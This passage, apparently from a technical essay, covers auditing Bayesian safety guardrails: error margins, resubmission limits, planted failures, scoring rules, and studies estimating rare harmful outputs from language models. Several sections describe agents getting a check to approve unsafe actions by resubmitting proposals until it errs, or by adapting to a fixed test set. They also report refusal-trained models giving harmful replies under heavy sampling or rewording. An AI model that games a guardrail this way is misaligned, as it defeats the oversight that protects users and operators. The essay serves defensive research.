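Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, they offer a weaker result. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe in the limit if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

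#### The margin for approximation error

A real Predictor only approximates the posterior predictive. Suppose its error is at most δ, except on a small share β of queries. Bengio and colleagues propose a margin of that size, so the shop would approve an action only if

reported risk + δ < C

With C at 1 in 10,000 and a reported risk of 1 in 100,000, δ must be below 9 in 100,000. Even if the Predictor were accurate to within 1 in 1,000, the shop would have to refuse every action. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work.

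The exceptional queries are a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They argue that such queries become rarer with more training, but give no rate. Rarity is measured over the queries the deployed system receives, and an agent that chooses its proposals influences which queries those are. If β is 1 in 1,000 and the errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different proposals has a 63% chance of including at least one with an error larger than the margin. Some of these errors will be overestimates that cause a refusal, after which the agent can submit another proposal.

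#### What the exclusion of honest mistakes leaves open

Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". The shop's false approval is such a mistake. The cause is a lack of compute if the Predictor leaves out the possibility that the billing job overlaps the migration, and a lack of data if it gives the writing theory too little weight because there are only two logs. Even a perfect Predictor would estimate the probability of harm at only 2 in 10,000 here, because it matches the posterior rather than the true risk.

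One wrong approval is enough to lose the payment records. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make that error, the argument from coordination gives a probability of 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The exclusion also leaves out how an agent can select for unintentional errors. The Predictor's errors may be scattered, but an agent that keeps trying actions will find the ones whose harm the Predictor underestimates. In the theorem's terms, fewer errors are then enough to make the Predictor dangerous, so R_shell would be larger and the bound weaker. Bengio and colleagues also place adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the Predictor outside their scope. Their argument, if accepted in full, addresses the worry about hidden goals, but a builder still has to deal with ordinary errors and with agents that select for them.

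### Reducing the effect of selection

The simplest remedy is to limit resubmissions. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of a false approval is 14% over three attempts and 64% over 20. Some resubmission is still useful because it corrects wrongful refusals. If the guardrail wrongly refuses 10% of acceptable actions, independently each time, allowing three attempts reduces that to 0.1%. The limit has to count every proposal with the same purpose, whichever agent makes it, because the risk depends on the total number of attempts. After the limit, the decision should go to a person or a fallback policy.

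The guardrail can also demand stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. To keep the total chance of a false approval at 5% over k candidates, it can allow each check an error of 5% / k. Under the zero-failure rule, the number of clean draws needed for each candidate is then

N ≈ ln(k / 0.05) / C

| Candidates | Clean draws for each at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
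| 20 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 |

The number of clean draws required grows slowly with the number of attempts, and the 5% limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. If nobody knows how many attempts the agent will make, the guardrail can allow attempt number j a 5% / (j(j + 1)) chance of error. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the agent makes. The first attempt then needs about 37,000 clean draws and the twentieth about 90,000.

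Lowering C without adding draws makes the guardrail refuse more low-risk actions. For the 20 versions whose estimates were typically off by a factor of three, C would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100,000 to keep the chance of a false approval at 5%. The guardrail would then refuse about 27% of actions with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, up from about 2%. A lower threshold still makes sense when more simulation isn't possible. In their paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues recommend a more conservative threshold whenever the interval around an estimate is wide.

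LawZero's design has a similar problem over a whole deployment, because α applies to each answer while the overall limit applies to all of them together. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the answers. If the limit allows the odds of harm to rise tenfold over 1,000 answers, and the increases in log-odds add up, an equal division lets each answer raise the odds by about 0.23%. They leave the practical rules for doing this to future work.

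Fresh samples matter because an agent can adapt to a fixed set. If the guardrail tests every script on the same 10,000 stored nights, an agent that learns from the verdicts will learn to write scripts that do well on those nights, and the estimate will no longer be accurate for other nights. One remedy is to confirm each approval with a second check on fresh samples. If the misses are independent, both checks miss the danger 0.25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through falls from 64% to about 5%.

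Testing each resubmission only on new draws also gives an unsafe script another chance to pass by luck, so the guardrail should keep every harmful outcome it has found. If the first check found a night when the billing job overlapped the migration, the guardrail should test each later version on that night too. A script with only superficial changes will lose the payments again, while one that pauses the billing job will not. An unsafe migration then gets through only if the first check misses the danger, which happens 5% of the time.

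When an agent learns over many tasks, builders can keep the guardrail's verdicts out of the agent's training. The Scientist AI paper also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It proposes that the guardrail use extra computation at decision time to detect and reject queries that exploit its weaknesses.

Besides that requirement, these measures need extra computation, and they work only if the guardrail can sometimes detect the danger. If the test copy has no billing job, the first version of the migration passes both checks, so there are no refusals to count.

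## Testing the estimates against failures of known probability

To find out how far a guardrail underestimates risk, an auditor needs failures whose true probability is known. Real failures rarely come with that figure, so the auditor has to create some. The audit has four steps:

1. Plant failures of known probability in the simulated system, in separate regions.
2. Run the guardrail and measure the share of those regions that its sampler reaches.
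3. Rerun the whole estimate many times and record how far the lowest results fall below the truth, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
4. Check the approvals, on the planted failures and then on real actions.

### Planting the failures

A planted failure needs a trigger whose probability the auditor can calculate. Suppose the shop's engineers have fixed both known failures, and the billing job starts at a random moment in an eight-hour night. The auditor changes the test copy so that the script corrupts a payment record if the job starts in a particular 29-second window. The night has 28,800 seconds, so the probability is about 1 in 1,000. If the trigger also requires an independent condition, such as a table size that occurs on one night in ten, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

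The planted failures should have different causes, such as timing, disk space, network delays and unusual payment amounts. If they all involve disk space, a guardrail that checks only for disk-space problems will pass the audit.

If the world model is a language model, the auditor can treat the appearance of some arbitrary word as the harm. Its probability is easy to measure even when the word almost never appears. For each output, Yang and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model gave the word at each step, stopping once the word appeared. A two-step output with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 10,000 has a sum of 4 in 10,000. The average of these sums over many outputs approaches the true probability, so they used it as their reference. For their rarest events in 50-token outputs, the reference had a relative standard error of 0.74%.

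The people who tune the guardrail should not see the planted failures used to test it. Wu and Hilton (2024) took a similar precaution in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They developed their methods on four kinds of input and kept four others for the final test.

The sampler of theories needs its own test. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses networks that learn to draw theories in proportion to their probability, and notes that nobody knows how to check efficiently whether such a network has learned the right proportions. An auditor can still check the sampler on a problem small enough to solve exactly. After two clean logs, for example, the writing theory has a posterior of 1/5, so a perfect sampler that draws ten theories will miss it in about 11% of runs. If the guardrail's sampler misses it in half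 of all runs, the sampler is faulty.

### The share of regions found

Suppose the guardrail's sampler reaches 38 of 40 planted regions. It missed 5%, but with only 40 regions the 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate is about 15%. Even if it had reached all 40, the limit would be about 7%. The auditor should also list the missed regions by location and probability, because two misses that both involve network delays suggest a specific gap in its coverage.

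Planted failures can also help estimate roughly how many real ones remain. If a search finds 30 of 40 planted failures and three real ones, and the real ones are equally easy to find, there are probably about four real failures in total. Real failures are likely to be harder to find, though, because the auditor can only plant kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Recreating past incidents that surprised the engineers would help a little. Planted failures can't reveal problems that depend on something missing from the test copy, such as a billing job.

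### How low the low runs fall

The auditor then repeats the estimate for each planted failure and calculates each run's log₁₀(estimate / true probability). A result of −2 means the estimate was a hundred times too low. The shop's old proposal, which almost never produced lost payments, would give −2 in 99% of runs and about +2 in the rest. Averaging the estimates would hide how often they were too low, so the auditor should report the fifth percentile of the log ratios, which is −2 here.

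The quantile log error that Yang and colleagues use doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. An auditor should keep the sign of the error, because only underestimates lead to false approvals. The auditor should also separately report the share of runs that return exactly zero.

With 59 reruns, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls in the lowest 5% of possible results. Each rerun has to repeat the failure search and build a new proposal from a new random start. If all 59 use the same proposal, they will miss the same failures and give similar estimates that are all too low.

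### Checking the approvals

An estimate can be badly wrong without changing the decision, so the auditor also counts approvals and refusals. Take the guardrail that draws 10,000 outcomes, 30% of them ordinary, and suppose its search overlooks the planted failure. A single ordinary draw that hits the failure is enough for a refusal. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and the shop's values for benefit and loss, the results would be:

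| True probability of the planted failure | Right decision | Share of runs that approve | Average cost of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Approve | 97% | 0.03 |
| 5 in 100,000 | Approve | 86% | 0.07 |
| 2 in 10,000 | Refuse | 55% | 0.55 |
| 5 in 10,000 | Refuse | 22% | 0.89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Refuse | 5% | 0.45 |

The failure that causes the most expected harm in the table has a probability five times the threshold. Less likely failures cause little expected harm each time the guardrail wrongly approves an action, and the guardrail usually catches more likely ones. An auditor who planted failures only at a probability of 1 in 1,000 would miss the worst case.

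The same data show whether the guardrail is calibrated. A calibrated guardrail is right on average at each level of reported risk, so about 1 in 100,000 of the actions it rates at a risk of 1 in 100,000 cause harm. If one in eleven of those actions has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest are rated correctly, the average true risk of the whole group is 1 in 10,000, which is the threshold.

That average depends on the share of dangerous cases in the auditor's test, which may differ from the share among the agent's proposals. If half of an agent's migrations have a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest 1 in 100,000, the guardrail can miss only 10% of the dangerous ones before the average risk of an approved migration reaches the threshold. If one in five is dangerous, it can miss 40%. An upper limit of 15% on the miss rate is therefore low enough for the second agent but not for the first.

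For real actions, the auditor can simulate a random sample of approved actions with far more draws than the guardrail used. This directly checks whether the guardrail tends to approve actions whose risk it underestimates, but it can't reveal mistakes in the world model because both simulations use the same one.

### Why field data are slow

Only real outcomes can test the world model. It takes about 30,000 approvals without harm to confirm with 95% confidence, by the 3/N rule, that approved actions carry a risk below 1 in 10,000. A shop that runs one migration a night would need 82 years to collect that many approvals. A thousand such shops could collect them in a month, provided each shop noticed every lost payment.

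The count also has to come from similar actions. Suppose 30 of 30,000 harmless approvals were for migrations and the rest were for reading files. If each migration had a 1 in 100 chance of losing payments, there would still be a 74% chance that all 30 went well.

Field data can refute an estimate much faster than they can confirm one. Suppose a guardrail reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one harm in 1,000 approvals is then 63%, compared with 1% if the reported risk were correct. One harm in the first 1,000 approvals is therefore strong evidence that the guardrail underestimates the risk, but by then a shop has already lost payments.

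### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the probability it actually believes. Two common proper rules are the log score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm). When harm occurs, they give:

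| Forecast of harm | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.98 |

The two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score, although one is 10,000 times lower than the other. An auditor who uses this score will barely notice when a guardrail gives a fatal action almost no chance of causing harm.

The log score works better here, but it can favour underestimates until harm happens. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 approvals pass without harm. In that case, a guardrail that reports 1 in 100,000 each time has a total penalty of 0.01, while one that reports the true risk has a penalty of 1.0. If one approval causes harm, the totals are 11.5 and 7.9, so the accurate guardrail scores better.

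With planted failures the auditor knows the true probability and can score the estimate without waiting for harm. Wu and Hilton use a rule called the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate

The loss depends only on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in a billion. Because an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, each method's estimates are first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has those true probabilities in deployment. The objection also applies to an audit, because a correction fitted to planted failures will work on real actions only if real failures cause the same errors in the estimates.

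Parulekar and Liu propose a family of rules that stay finite at zero. The penalty adds up the distance from the truth at every probability t between the truth and the estimate, and weights each by

1 / (t + ε)^α

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and α sets how much more heavily the rule penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the rule is the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, it penalizes both about equally.

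Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000, and one guardrail's estimate is a hundred times too low while another's is a hundred times too high. The table shows how much worse each guardrail does, on average, than one that reports the true risk.

| Scoring rule | Reports 1 in 100,000 | Reports 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.0036 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.000001 | 0.0098 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 94 | 3.6 |
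| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | 16 | 16 |

The log and Brier scores both penalise the overestimate more, although in the shop only the underestimate leads to a wrong decision. The Itakura–Saito loss suits the shop better because it penalises underestimates more. A rule with a smaller α would suit a guardrail that blocks too much harmless work. The auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results, because the choice can determine which guardrail looks better.

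### Tests on language models

Nobody seems to have published an audit like this for a full Bayesian guardrail. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token as its next one. They used three models and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once. The measured probabilities are rough at the low end of the range, because a 1-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

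Two of the methods searched for inputs that produce the token and used importance sampling. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, works without finding such an input. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. All three methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But before the adjustment, many of the importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were exactly zero.

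Parulekar and Liu compared the same methods with one of their own, which moves through the model's activations towards the event in stages. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did better on two models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it mostly overestimated.

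Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. They put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

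To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers built a proposal distribution by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance and then partly mixing the original model back in. Estimates from 1,000 draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples from the original model, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

That is good evidence for harms more common than about 1 in 1,000, but much weaker evidence near the shop's threshold. If one of 10,000 sampled replies is harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found nothing, so it could not detect errors on those requests. The researchers raised every estimate below 1 in a million to that value, so an estimate of zero would appear only a thousand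 times too low if the reference probability was 1 in 1,000.

#### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to try to predict how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment would be. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the logarithm of the highest such probability roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies that logarithm by about the same factor.

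Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability is then −13.8 for 100 queries and −9.2 for 1,000, which is two thirds as large. If each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by two thirds again, the riskiest query will have a probability of about 2 in 1,000 among 10,000 queries and 17 in 1,000 among 100,000.

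Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest queries in tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In a separate test, which used forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for attacking the model, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

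The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a builder should not rely on any single forecast. Jones and colleagues also assumed that deployment queries resemble the test queries, which is not true of an agent that changes its proposals after each refusal.

#### Mixing in a less safe model

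A method from May 2026 estimates the probability of a rare failure using a version of the model that fails often. At each step, it blends the two models' scores for every possible next token. It measures the failure rate at blends where failures are common, then extends the trend to the original model. If the rate is 10% when the original has a weight of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 1 in 100,000 at a weight of 1, which is the original model alone.

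The test used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times out of 100. The aim was to identify the requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. But this result measures only whether the method ranks the requests correctly. It does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low, because estimates that were all a hundred times too low would produce the same ranking.

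The method can underestimate when the world model and its altered version fail in different ways. If the shop's world model is a language model, engineers could make a version that describes more accidents. Suppose that version often describes a full disk but never describes the billing job starting during the migration. The trend would then reflect only full disks, and the estimate would be 1 in 100,000 however likely lost payments were. Testing with a planted failure that the altered version does not produce would reveal the problem.

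### From a model's output to harm in the world

All these tests measure how often a model produces certain text. Like Iterative Unalignment, they can't show whether the shop's real billing job waits. They also require a way to recognise harm. The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet know how to build the detector of catastrophic actions that its approach requires, and Angell and colleagues list their automatic judge's mistakes as a source of error.

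The same audit methods apply here, but an estimate can change greatly with a request's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewrites of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such jumps, but plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful replies after far fewer attempts. An auditor should therefore submit each planted failure several times, with the script's variables renamed or its steps described differently, and check that the estimate stays about the same.

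### What the report should contain

An audit report should show the owner what the guardrail estimated and where the estimate could be wrong. The report for the migration with the billing job paused might contain these entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Upper limit | 7.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, from 40,000 harmless ordinary draws |
| Regions searched | Free disk space and the timing of the billing job, but not power failures or corrupt backups |
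| Planted failures missed | 2 of 40, both involving network delays, with their true probabilities and the fifth-percentile log error |
| Fallback action | Before the script starts, keep the old table and alert an engineer. Once it has started, finish it unless stopping is safer |

The upper limit is below the threshold, so the owner could approve the migration based on that figure, but the two missed failures are a reason to test network delays first.
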